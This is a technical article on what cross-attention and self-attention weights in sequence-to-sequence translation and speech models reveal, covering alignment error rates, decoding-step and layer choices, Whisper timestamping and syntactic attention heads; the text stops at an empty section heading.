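# What attention weights in sequence-to-sequence models reveal about how the model uses its input

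## How attention works in an encoder-decoder model

An encoder-decoder model, or sequence-to-sequence model, is a neural network that takes one sequence as input and produces another, as in machine translation, summarisation and speech recognition. The encoder turns the input into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder uses them to produce the output one piece at a time. At each output step, attention gives every input position a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the encoder's vectors.

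Attention weights are easy to print and inspect, so people often use them, explicitly or implicitly, to justify a translation model's choice of a word, as Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) observed in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*. How well the weights can justify that choice depends on where they enter the computation and on what other information affects the prediction.

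### Tokens and the target prefix

A model reads and writes text as tokens. A token can be a whole word, but a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words cannot include every surname and German compound. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addressed this with byte pair encoding, a method borrowed from data compression. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol, so common words become single tokens and rare words remain split into several. In the paper's toy example, the method learns merges from *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, then splits the unseen word *lower* into *low* and *er*. Each token of a split word has its own attention weight, and Sennrich and colleagues expected the network to place more attention on different tokens at different steps.

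In speech-to-text models, the input is sound rather than words. The recognisers in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) take in a set of sound features every 10 milliseconds and shorten that series by a factor of four, so neighbouring encoder positions are 40 milliseconds apart.

Generation runs token by token. For an input $x$ and an output $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the model computes

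$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the target prefix, the tokens already on the page. At step $t$ the decoder combines the encoder's vectors with the prefix, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds a likely one to the prefix and starts again, until it produces a token that marks the end of the sentence. (Most systems keep several candidate translations going at once, which changes nothing here.) So every prediction has two sources, and sometimes the prefix does most of the work. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021), Ferrando and Costa-jussà give the example of *gentlemen* after *ladies and*: the prefix contributes heavily to that word, as any English speaker would guess.

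### Score, softmax, weighted sum

The first encoder-decoder translation models encoded the whole input into a single fixed-length vector, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this vector was the bottleneck, so they gave the decoder a new combination of input vectors at every step.

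Their encoder has two recurrent networks that process the sentence one word at a time, carrying a state forward. One runs left to right and the other right to left. Joining their states at word $j$ gives the vector $h_j$, which carries information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words around $j$. Even in this first design, then, the vector at a word's position blends information about that word with information about other words, which later writers call context mixing.

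To write output word $i$, the decoder scores each input position against its own previous state $s_{i-1}$, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and takes the weighted sum:

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j .$$

The scorer $a$ is a small neural network trained together with the rest of the model on translations, without labels showing which words correspond.

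Suppose the input has three words and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the decoder receives $0.67h_1 + 0.24h_2 + 0.09h_3$. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A weight of 0.67 therefore means that a position matched better than the others at this step, though the match may still be poor.

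The decoder then computes its next state, $s_i = f(s_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, c_i)$, from its previous state, the previous output word and the context vector $c_i$. The previous state and output word can therefore affect the prediction without going through $c_i$, and the attention weights don't measure how much they do.

Adding attention improved the translator's English-to-French BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75 when both versions were trained on sentences of up to 50 words. *Bleu* (Papineni et al., 2002) introduced this score, which is the usual automatic measure of translation quality. It measures how many words and short runs of words a machine translation shares with professional reference translations, and penalizes translations that are too short.

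### Queries, keys and values

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and built a model, the Transformer, in which attention does all the moving of information between positions. Each attention computation works with three kinds of vector, all of them learned projections of the model's internal states. A query belongs to the position that is gathering information. Each position it can draw on has a key, which the model compares with the query, and a value, which is what that position contributes to the sum. With the queries, keys and values stacked in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

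$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

The score is now a dot product. Vaswani and colleagues divide it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. They do this because vectors with many entries tend to have large dot products, and large scores make the gradients of softmax so small that training hardly changes its output. Their keys have 64 entries, so they divide by 8, and raw products of 16, 8 and 0 would become the scores 2, 1 and 0 in the example above.

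An input position's attention weight depends on its key, but the position contributes its value vector, scaled by that weight. A position with a large weight can therefore still contribute little if its value vector is small.

A Transformer also runs several of these computations in parallel, each in an attention head with its own projections and attention weights. The 2017 base model has eight heads per attention layer. It concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Using one head instead of eight, with the same amount of computation, lowered the BLEU score for English-to-German translation by 0.9.

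The model uses this machinery in three places:

- In encoder self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the input sequence, and every input position can draw on every other. This is where context mixing happens in a Transformer.
- Decoder self-attention does the same among the output tokens, except that a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity and so their weights to 0. Through it the target prefix enters each prediction.
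- Cross-attention takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output. Its weights run from output tokens to input positions, and they are what people usually mean when they talk of a translator's attention.

The base model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, and for every sentence it produces 48 tables of weights of each kind, 144 in all.

The residual connection around each attention layer also affects how to read those tables. A Transformer adds the layer's output to the existing state and rescales the sum, giving $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$. In the cross-attention layer, $x$ is the decoder's own state $s_t$, which already holds information from the target prefix, and the sublayer's output is the information the heads take from the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà write the sum as $attn_t + s_t$. The weights over the source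 only divide up $attn_t$, and they add up to 1 at every step however small $attn_t$ is. They therefore don't show when $attn_t$ is tiny compared with $s_t$ and the source contributes almost nothing through that layer.

Decoder-only language models, which most current chatbots use, have no encoder and therefore no cross-attention. Source text and translation form a single sequence, and masked self-attention covers both. Translation research has largely moved to these models. *DLUT and GTCOM's Large Language Model Based Translation System for WMT25*, an entry in the field's 2025 shared competition, describes a "paradigm shift" away from specialised encoder-decoder models, although its comparison across five language pairs found that strong encoder-decoder systems were still competitive in BLEU. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*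 (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shift in translation that takes surrounding sentences into account. But Papi and colleagues describe cross-attention as widely used in speech-to-text systems, where developers rely on its weights to timestamp words and guide live transcription and translation, so what the weights mean matters in practice.

### How a heatmap is made

Bahdanau and colleagues plotted attention weights as heatmaps, with the English source words along one axis and the French output words along the other. They shaded each cell from black for 0 to white for 1, so each row shows how one output word's attention is spread over the source. The plots have a bright diagonal, with departures where the two languages order words differently. For example, *European Economic Area* becomes *zone économique européenne*, and the bright cells match *zone* with *Area*, *économique*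 with *Economic*, and *européenne* with *European*. They showed four sentences, three of them chosen at random from the test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown vocabulary, and judged the results by eye.

Their model had one set of attention weights, so the picture left no weights out. A Transformer with 48 cross-attention tables needs some way of boiling them down, and the usual one is an average:

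$$\overline{\alpha}_{t,j} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(\ell,h)\in S} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{t,j},$$

where $S$ may be all the heads $h$ in one layer $\ell$, one head across the layers, or everything. Ferrando and Costa-jussà average the four heads of each layer in their German-English model. For a sharper picture they then keep only the source token with the highest average for each output token.

Averaging attention weights across heads hides what each head attends to. If one head puts all its weight on a verb and another puts all of it on the verb's subject, the average is 0.5 on each, the same as if both heads had split their weight evenly. The average also counts all heads equally, even though each head's output passes through its own part of the final matrix, which can enlarge it or nearly cancel it. Averaging over layers makes the weights even harder to interpret, because the queries in a late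 layer already contain information that earlier layers gathered through attention.

Averaging attention heads can cancel noise and give a better picture than any single head. Papi and colleagues compared cross-attention with saliency, a score for how much each piece of the input affects the output. Researchers compute saliency from gradients (how fast the output probability changes as an input vector changes) or by altering the input and measuring how the prediction changes. Papi and colleagues did the latter, blanking out parts of the sound. Their English speech recogniser had six decoder layers of eight heads. In the last layer, the individual heads' correlations with saliency ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, while the average of the eight heads reached 0.588. Including the other five layers in the average lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.577, and the first layer alone had a correlation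 of only 0.111. The choice of layers therefore makes a large difference, and someone looking at a finished heatmap may not know which ones were used.

### Four things a high weight might mean

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which can be tested, for instance by erasing those parts. A person's sense that the map looks right cannot test the claim, since someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the map. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, because any explanation simpler than the model must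 lose something.

By that standard, the bright diagonals in the 2014 attention maps were plausible, but it was not known whether they were faithful. Even the word "faithful" can cover different claims about what a weight shows. Moradi and colleagues give the example of a German sentence that ends in *für alle verfügbar machen* ("make accessible to all"). When their translation model outputs *accessible*, most of the attention is on *verfügbar*. A reader could interpret that in several ways.

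1. The words correspond: *verfügbar* is the German for *accessible* here. This is a claim about two languages, and one can check it against word alignments, the links that human annotators draw between a sentence and its translation.
2. The head has a recognisable role, such as finding the source word that is due for translation. One sentence cannot establish this; it takes a pattern over many. Maka and colleagues, whose own experiments are on decoder-only models, point out that "function" is itself ambiguous. A head may attend to a certain relation on average, the model may do worse when experimenters take that attention away, or it may do better when they add more.
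3. Much information flows from *verfügbar* into the decoder. That depends on the size of the value vector as well as on the weight.
4. The output depends on it: with the attention elsewhere, the model would have written something other than *accessible*. To find out, one has to move the attention and see.

Bahdanau and colleagues described $\alpha_{ij}$ in two ways, first as the probability that a target word is the translation of a source word and then as the importance of that source position in generating the target word. Their own example shows how these can differ. Their model translated *the man* as *l'homme*, and while writing *l'* it gave weight to *man* as well as to *the*. If the weights are meant to show which words correspond, the weight on *man* is a mistake. But it makes sense as a measure of importance, because the choice among the French articles *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'*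 depends on the noun that follows, and a model that ignored *man* would have had to guess.

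## Attention maps as word alignments

Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted the bright cells in their English-French attention maps as word alignments, which they thought suited translation better than the alignments in older statistical systems. Those systems either link two words or don't, and they have to link words with no counterpart to an artificial empty word. Attention can spread its weight over a phrase of any length, so it doesn't need an empty word.

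Later tools were interactive. Seq2Seq-Vis (Strobelt et al., 2018) displays the attention between source and output words so that a developer can look for the step where a translation went wrong. A developer who traces a mistranslated word back to the source this way assumes that the weights lead to the right word. People can test this assumption by linking the words of two sentences by hand and comparing those links with the weights.

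### Scoring a map against human links

Some links between a sentence and its translation are obvious. Others are debatable, especially among function words and in idioms. Annotators therefore mark a set of sure links $S$ and a larger set of possible links $P$, which includes the sure ones. To get links out of an attention map, researchers usually pick, for each target word, the source word with the most attention. If $A$ is the resulting set, the alignment error rate (AER), which Och and Ney introduced in 2000, is

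$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}.$$

Suppose a map yields five links and the annotators marked four sure ones. Three of the five are sure links, a fourth is only possible, and the last is wrong, so four of the five lie in $P$. The error rate is $1 - (3+4)/(4+5) = 1 - 7/9$, or about 0.22, which some papers report as 22%. A perfect set of links scores 0. Proposing a possible link does not raise the error rate, since it adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator, while a wrong link adds 1 only to the denominator.

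The score uses only the source word with the highest weight for each target word, so a top weight of 0.35 counts the same as one of 0.95, and every target word gets a link even if the annotators gave it none. The annotators also linked the words of a human translation, so the experimenter has to feed that translation to the decoder and record the weights at each step. Ferrando and Costa-jussà point out that the model might have produced a different translation on its own, in which case the human links don't describe its output.

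### Where attention leaves the aligned word

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, ran this test on two recurrent German-to-English translation models, using 508 sentences with 10,534 word links marked by people. The models differed only in that one used "input feeding", where the decoder's state at each step includes the result of the previous step's attention. Input feeding lowered the error rate from 0.60 to 0.37, not far from the 0.31 of GIZA++, a standard statistical aligner. It also improved the translations, raising the BLEU score on those sentences from 23.85 to 27.18.

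So better alignment and better translation went together, and it would be natural to conclude that attention ought to match the human links as closely as possible. Ghader and Monz tested that idea by sorting the target words by part of speech. They also switched to a measure that takes in the whole row of weights. If annotators linked a target word $y_t$ to two source words, each gets a share $g_{t,j}$ of 0.5, and the attention loss is the cross-entropy between these shares and the weights:

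$$L(y_t) = -\sum_j g_{t,j} \log \alpha_{t,j}.$$

Attention followed the human word alignments most closely for nouns. Its loss against those alignments was almost twice as large for verbs, yet the model predicted verbs better than nouns. How closely attention matched the alignments had little correlation with how well the model predicted individual verbs, but the correlation was higher for nouns.

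On average, 54% of the attention fell on the source words that annotators had linked to the target word. The share was 73% for numbers and 68% for nouns, but 49% for verbs, 45% for pronouns and 36% for particles such as *off* and *up*. Annotators linked an average of 1.1 source words to each noun and 1.2 to each verb, so the number of links doesn't explain the gap between nouns and verbs.

Ghader and Monz then parsed the German sentences to find out where the rest of the attention went. When the model was generating a verb, 16% of this remainder went to adverbs (including negation), and 9% each to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. They conclude that the model needs these words to translate the verb. This is plausible because the form of an English verb depends on its subject and auxiliaries, but they didn't test whether removing attention from the subject made the verb's translation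 worse. The decoder also had the correct English prefix, which may be what makes verbs easy to predict. Punctuation received 14% of the remainder for verbs and 28% for conjunctions, which is hard to explain as useful context. Ferrando and Costa-jussà later found many similar alignment errors in a Transformer, with words linked to the final full stop or the end-of-sentence token.

### Maps that are off by one

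A map can also be wrong almost everywhere while the translation is good. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) examined recurrent translators from the University of Edinburgh in six directions. They had no human links for the models' output, so they compared attention with the links from fast-align, another statistical aligner. In five directions, the most attended source word matched fast-align's choice between 72.5% and 78.0% of the time. For German to English, the figure was only 14.9%, compared with 77.2% for English to German. In the German-to-English example they plot, every link appears to be off by one position. Koehn and Knowles had no intuitive explanation for this, and they had seen such large divergences under other data conditions too.

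One possible cause is context mixing, which would let a decoder learn to get information about a word from a neighbouring position. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021) found this in a small model, which they describe in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*. They trained it on an artificial command language in which *run twice* becomes *RUN RUN*. With a recurrent encoder, the vector for *twice* depended on the verb before it. Apart from a component for position, the vector for *twice* after *run* was about the same as the vector for *run*, so the decoder could write *RUN* while attending to *twice*. A second version of the model had no recurrence, so the vector for *twice* contained no information about *run*, and the decoder attended to *run* instead. Both versions produce the same output, but only the second version's attention map matches the alignment a human annotator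 would mark.

Removing the encoder does not always repair bad links, so mixing cannot be their whole explanation. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) reports that in translators without an encoder, where source words cannot absorb their context, alignments improved for German-English but got worse for Chinese-English. Context in the encoder can evidently help attention find the right word as well as displace it. For example, it might help distinguish two occurrences of the same word.

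### Which layer, and which step

Transformers raise a further difficulty because they have several layers of cross-attention, which produce different alignments. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* that Transformer attention had seemed to align words badly because researchers were reading the weights at the wrong decoding step.

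At step $i$ the decoder takes in the previous token, $y_{i-1}$, and predicts $y_i$. The usual method links $y_i$ to the source word with the most attention at that step, even though the decoder computes those weights before it chooses $y_i$. For example, a translation of the German sentence *Morgen fahre ich nach Berlin* could begin with *Tomorrow* or with *I*. The first row of weights is the same either way, because the source and the empty prefix are the same. *Tomorrow* should link to *Morgen* and *I* to *ich*, but a single row can't have its maximum on both.

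Chen and colleagues therefore align $y_i$ using the attention weights from step $i+1$, when $y_i$ is the decoder's input and the weights can depend on which word it is. Let $W^{\ell}_{i,j}$ be the weight on source word $j$ at step $i$, averaged over the heads of layer $\ell$. They score the alignment between $y_i$ and source word $j$ as $W^{\ell}_{i+1,j}$ instead of the usual $W^{\ell}_{i,j}$.

The best layer depends on the step. In the lower layers, the decoder's state still mostly represents the token it has just taken in, while in the higher layers it moves towards the token it is about to predict. Early layers therefore give better links for the input token and late layers for the output token, a pattern that Ferrando and Costa-jussà also describe. Earlier researchers chose the layer by checking every one against the human-made links in the test set. To choose layers without these links,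 Chen and colleagues train one model in each direction, German to English and English to German, and pick the pair of layers whose links agree best. At test time they merge the links from the two models.

Their comparison covers three language pairs. The figures below are alignment error rates in per cent, after merging.

| Source of the links | German-English | French-English | Romanian-English |
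|---|---|---|---|
| Attention at the output step, one layer | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
| Attention at the output step, average of all layers | 39.8 | 21.2 | 32.7 |
| Attention at the input step, one layer | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |
| Attention at the input step, average of all layers | 45.5 | 55.1 | 65.3 |
| Gradient saliency | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| Masking each source word in turn | 34.4 | 23.1 | 35.6 |
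| GIZA++ | 17.8 | 6.1 | 26.0 |

Reading a word's links one step later, when the word is the decoder's input, lowers the alignment error by 7 to 10 points without changing the translation models, and makes attention as accurate as GIZA++. The choice of layer matters even more. Averaging all the layers at that step makes the links very inaccurate, presumably because the upper layers already attend to the source of the next word, so the average mixes links for two different words.

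The 6.6% error rate for French-English comes from combining two translators. Alone, the French-to-English translator had an error rate of 17.1% and the English-to-French one 16.1%. Error rates are also hard to compare across papers. On the same 508 German-English sentences, GIZA++ had an error rate of 17.8% here but 31% in Ghader and Monz's experiment.

The saliency row in the table refers to a method proposed by Ding, Xu and Koehn in 2019, which averages gradient saliency over several noisy copies of the input. In principle this avoids the problem of context mixing, because the gradient runs through the encoder back to the input words, whereas an attention weight stops at the encoder's output. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, though, saliency does about as well as attention at the output step and 9 to 11 points worse than attention at the input step. It also takes much more computation.

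On these figures, attention is better than saliency for building a word aligner. But the better attention links are flawed as an explanation of why the model chose a word, because the weights at step $i+1$ can't have influenced $y_i$, which the decoder had already produced. Ferrando and Costa-jussà similarly argue that links from the decoder's input show how closely the model's representation of a target word resembles that of its source word, and reveal less about how the source influenced the output. They therefore use the output step in their own analysis, despite its worse error rate. Saliency measures sensitivity at the moment of prediction, so it can be right about the model even where the alignment error rate counts a mistake, as may be the case with *man* and *l'*.

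### Diagonals that come from position

The bright diagonal is the feature that makes attention maps look convincing, and a model can produce one without comparing any words. Aitken and colleagues showed this by splitting each hidden state into three parts:

$$h_t = \mu_t + \chi_x + \Delta h_t.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average state at position $t$ over many sentences, so it reflects only position. $\chi_x$ is the average of what remains after subtracting $\mu_t$, taken over all occurrences of the word $x$. $\Delta h_t$ is the remainder, which includes the effect of context. In their models the attention score is the dot product of a decoder state and an encoder state, so it is a sum of nine products, and one can see which of them produce the map.

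Aitken and colleagues started with a toy task in which each letter becomes its number in the alphabet, so that B, A, C, A, D becomes 2, 1, 3, 1, 4. The trained models' attention maps were nearly diagonal, and the product of the two position parts accounted for this pattern completely. The decoder attended to the third input while writing the third output, no matter which letter was there. When the order of the output was reversed, the models learned a diagonal running the other way, again based on position. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, the right place to attend depended on the letters, and the product of the position parts became negligible.

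Real translation falls between these cases. The researchers trained the same simple models on more than 30 million English-French sentence pairs of up to 15 tokens, and none of the nine products dominated. Position contributed most near the start of a sentence. It is less useful further along because the French sentences were about 20% longer on average and the offset between matching words varies from sentence to sentence. These models had a single attention computation and no self-attention, so the relative contributions of the products may not hold for a full Transformer.

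A diagonal map can still be correct. In the letter task, the third output does depend on the third input. But when two languages have similar word order, a map based on position would score quite well against human links, and you couldn't tell from the score that it was based on position. Places where word order changes give better evidence that the weights respond to the words. In the 2014 maps, the jump from *zone* to *Area* in *European Economic Area* is stronger evidence of this than the long diagonals on either side of it.

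### From translation to slots and speech

Engineers have also used the correspondence in attention maps outside translation, and the results are a fairly demanding test of how strong that correspondence is. In *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, Juraska and Walker (2021) worked on systems that turn a list of facts into a sentence. Each fact is a slot with a value, such as a video game's rating or its genres, and a common error is omitting one. They fine-tuned T5 and BART, two pretrained encoder-decoder Transformers, and used cross-attention to track which slots the text had mentioned.

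The layers behaved much as they did for Chen and colleagues. In the first layer, the input token that the decoder had just copied received a very high weight. After the model wrote *third*, for example, the weight went to *third* in the input. In higher layers, the weight went to input tokens that the model was likely to express next, including those it would paraphrase, so *poor* received attention as the model began to write *distasteful*. Juraska and Walker turned these patterns into rules with thresholds. A first-layer weight above 0.9 counts as a verbatim mention. An average weight above 0.4 over the lower half of the layers (0.3 for BART) counts as a probable paraphrase. If a slot still receives a weight above 0.1 when the sentence is about to end, the program cancels any probable mention of it.

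The program then chooses the sentence with the fewest apparent errors from a pool of ten candidates. With the smallest T5 on video-game data, the share of slots that were missing, wrong or repeated fell from 0.95% to 0.49%. On restaurant descriptions, which Juraska and Walker hadn't used to set the thresholds, it fell from 2.85% to 0.04%. Rules they had written by hand for the same purpose, over dozens of hours, reduced it to 0.24% on the video-game data and 0.02% on the restaurant descriptions.

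Attention maps sometimes fail as word alignments. For slots with yes-or-no values, attention tends to fall on the slot's name, with little on its value. One output sentence described *RollerCoaster Tycoon* as unavailable on Linux, although the input listed it as available, and the program found no error. The upper layers also attend to input that the model never mentions. In one example, the input listed *Xbox*, and the word received attention at two points where the sentence could have mentioned platforms but didn't. A reader of that heatmap would have linked *Xbox* to unrelated words.

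Speech recognition allows a stricter test, because the time at which a word ends can be measured. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) studied Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder speech recogniser, in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*. Its medium-sized version has 24 decoder layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 384 cross-attention maps for every recording. To get timestamps, Yeh and colleagues looked for a path through a map that pairs tokens with stretches of sound and never goes backwards in either. They counted a word as correct if Whisper recognised it correctly and its predicted end was within 50 or 100 milliseconds of the true one. Earlier studies had typically allowed 200 milliseconds or more. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted word endings that are correct with the share of true endings found.

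Most of the 384 heads turned out to be useless for this purpose, and a few were very good. The challenge is to find the good ones without knowing the answer. Yeh and colleagues score each map $A$ by how concentrated its rows and columns are:

$$s(A) = \sum_k \lVert A_{k,\cdot}\rVert_2 + \sum_t \lVert A_{\cdot,t}\rVert_2,$$

where row $k$ belongs to an output token and column $t$ to a moment of sound. A row with all its weight in one place has a norm of 1, and a row split evenly between two places has a norm of about 0.71. The ten maps with the highest scores then go into an average. These are the results on TIMIT, a collection of recordings with phonetic transcriptions:

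| Source of the timestamps | F1 at 50 ms | F1 at 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Best single head for each recording, picked with the true times, word pieces | 76.0 | 93.4 |
| Best single head for each recording, picked with the true times, characters | 90.4 | 96.3 |
| Ten most concentrated heads, characters | 80.7 | 94.7 |
| Average of the upper half of the layers, word pieces | 64.0 | 87.6 |
| Whisper's own fixed set of heads, word pieces | 41.2 | 67.1 |
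| Gradients, word pieces | 63.2 | 86.6 |
| Montreal Forced Aligner | 91.0 | 98.0 |

Ten of Whisper's heads come within about 10 points of the Montreal Forced Aligner, a dedicated alignment tool shown in the last row, at the tighter tolerance. On recorded meetings, the same ten-head method reached only 61.9 at 50 milliseconds. The rows for the best single head show a ceiling rather than a working method, since picking the best of 384 maps by comparing them with the correct alignment is bound to produce a good score.

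A concentrated attention head doesn't necessarily align well. The most concentrated head scored 35.2 on TIMIT and was never the best aligner for any recording, while an average of all 384 heads scored 42.4. The method works because the good heads are usually among the ten most concentrated. The rule that the path can't go backwards also helps by forcing even a blurred map into a sensible order.

Whisper normally writes in word pieces, many of them whole words. Yeh and colleagues let it finish a transcript, then fed the same text back to the decoder one character at a time and recorded the attention from this second run. The resulting timestamps are more accurate than those from word pieces, but the attention weights behind them played no part in producing the transcript, so they can't directly explain how Whisper produced it.

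Correct alignments can also be used to check the output. Whisper sometimes produces text that has no basis in the audio, particularly when the clip is short. To detect this in *NPUsper*, a live transcription system for phones and laptops, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use attention from the final decoder layer, where they found that it followed the sound most sharply. For each new content word, the system finds the moments in the audio where attention has risen most and fallen most since the previous content word. If the rise comes earlier in the audio than the fall, attention has jumped backwards, and the system discards the word and stops. They exclude punctuation because its attention is spread over the whole recording. The rule suits transcription because the words are written in the order they were spoken. In translation, it would reject correct output that reorders a phrase.

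### Why a correct link may not explain the word

Annotators can link *für* to *for* without any translation model, so a low error rate against their links shows only that one can recover word correspondences from the attention weights. The model may not have needed the linked word, since it often had another way to produce the translation.

The model can also predict a word from the target prefix, the part of the translation already written. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured how much the German source and the English prefix each contributed to predicting each word of a translation. Their example sentence thanks a Mr Burtone for his report. The German has *für*, an obvious partner for *for*, but the English word *thanking* strongly influenced the prediction of *for*. Similarly, *by* depended mainly on the prefix, and above all on *begin*, as in *begin by thanking*. The model splits *Burtone*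 into three tokens, and it predicted the first almost entirely from the source, because English grammar could not suggest the name. The prediction of the second token already drew on the first.

The decoder can also get the information it needs from a different source position. When the encoder has copied information about a word into its neighbour's vector, as with *run twice*, the decoder can write the right word without attending to the position an annotator would choose. This affects attempts to improve translation models by training their attention to match alignments. By 2017 these attempts had given mixed results, with the large gains in online shopping text, which is full of product names. Ghader and Monz suggest that the training helps with nouns, where attention should be on the aligned word anyway, but that for verbs it would draw attention away from the subjects, objects and auxiliaries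 that the decoder was using.

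## Attention heads that follow sentence structure

Word alignments link words across two languages, so researchers can use them to test only cross-attention. In encoder self-attention, the words of the input attend to one another, so researchers compare the weights with the sentence's grammar instead. Some heads seem to follow grammatical relations. For example, one head may attend from each verb to its object, and another from each subject to its verb.

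Comparing a head's attention weights with a parse shows whether they match the syntax of the sentence. Removing the head shows whether the translation gets worse without it. If it does, the model may have lost track of the syntax, or it may have lost something else that the head supplied. Few experiments distinguish between these explanations, although people often assume the first once a head has passed both tests.

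### Comparing a head with a parse

A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on and labels the relation between them. In *Dogs chase small cats*, *Dogs* is the subject of *chase*, *cats* is its object, and *small* modifies *cats*. To test whether a head gives the most weight to each verb's subject, a researcher runs many parsed sentences through the encoder and records the token with the highest weight for each verb. The head's accuracy for the subject relation is the percentage of verbs for which that token is the subject.

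A head can get high accuracy without using grammar. In *Dogs chase small cats*, a head that always attends to the previous token attends from *chase* to *Dogs* and from *cats* to *small*, so it finds both the subject and the adjective. In *Dogs in cities chase small cats*, it attends from *chase* to *cities* and misses the subject, but it still finds the adjective. English adjectives come right before their nouns so often that few sentences would show that the head finds them by position alone.

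Researchers therefore compute a positional baseline. For each relation, they find the most common distance between the two words and calculate how accurate a head would be if it always attended to the word at that distance. Only accuracy above this baseline is evidence that the head follows the relation itself.

### What the important heads attend to

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues applied this test to Transformers with 48 encoder heads. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, each on 2.5 million sentence pairs from the WMT translation competition, and another English-to-Russian model on 6 million subtitle pairs from OpenSubtitles.

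They first looked for the heads that contributed most to the output, using a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the token that the model ranks highest and distributes that score backwards through the network. Where a neuron $v$ is a weighted sum of earlier neurons, each earlier neuron $u$ receives the share

$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

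of the relevance of $v$. If two neurons added 3 and 1 to the sum, the first gets three quarters. Voita and colleagues added up the relevance of each head's neurons, normalised the totals within each layer, and averaged them over a set of test translations. The method ignores the network's nonlinear functions, so it gives an estimate of importance, and it doesn't show what would happen without the head.

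In each layer, a few heads were far more important than the others. Most of these were also "confident", meaning that their highest attention weight was large on average. Voita and colleagues examined these heads' attention maps and identified three roles.

A positional head gives its highest weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. That position was always the previous or the next token. These heads were among the most important and the most confident, with an average highest weight above 0.8.

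A head counts as syntactic if its accuracy for one of four relations is at least 10% above the positional baseline. The parses came from CoreNLP, an automatic parser. The table gives the best head's accuracy for each relation in the English-Russian models, in per cent, with the baseline after the slash.

| Attention from → to | WMT model | OpenSubtitles model |
|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
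| Subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

In the subtitle model, the 77% for subjects is a larger gain over the baseline than the 81% for adjectives, because always attending to a fixed position gives 45% for subjects and 80% for adjectives. The results for objects exceed the baseline by 15 to 38 points, which is strong evidence that some heads match a syntactic relation. Even so, the best verb-to-subject head in the WMT model misses the subject more than half the time.

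Subject heads were much more accurate in the subtitle model. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because subtitles vary more in grammatical person. About 53% of subjects in the subtitles are in the first or second person (*I*, *we*, *you*), compared with 9% in the WMT data, which would make identifying the subject more useful for choosing a Russian verb form. They did not test this explanation, and their comparison of Russian, German and French didn't allow strong conclusions about the effect of the target language.

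The accuracy scores also exclude the end-of-sentence token, so a head could put most of its weight there and still count as finding the subject, as long as the subject had the highest weight among the remaining tokens.

The third role, attending to rare words, has nothing to do with syntax. In all four models, one first-layer head played this role and was much more important than the others in that layer, although its weights were not very concentrated. Voita and colleagues looked at sentences whose rarest token was not among the 500 most frequent tokens. In the OpenSubtitles model, the head pointed to the rarest token in 66% of these sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In the WMT models, it pointed to one of the two rarest in more than half.

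### Trees from attention weights

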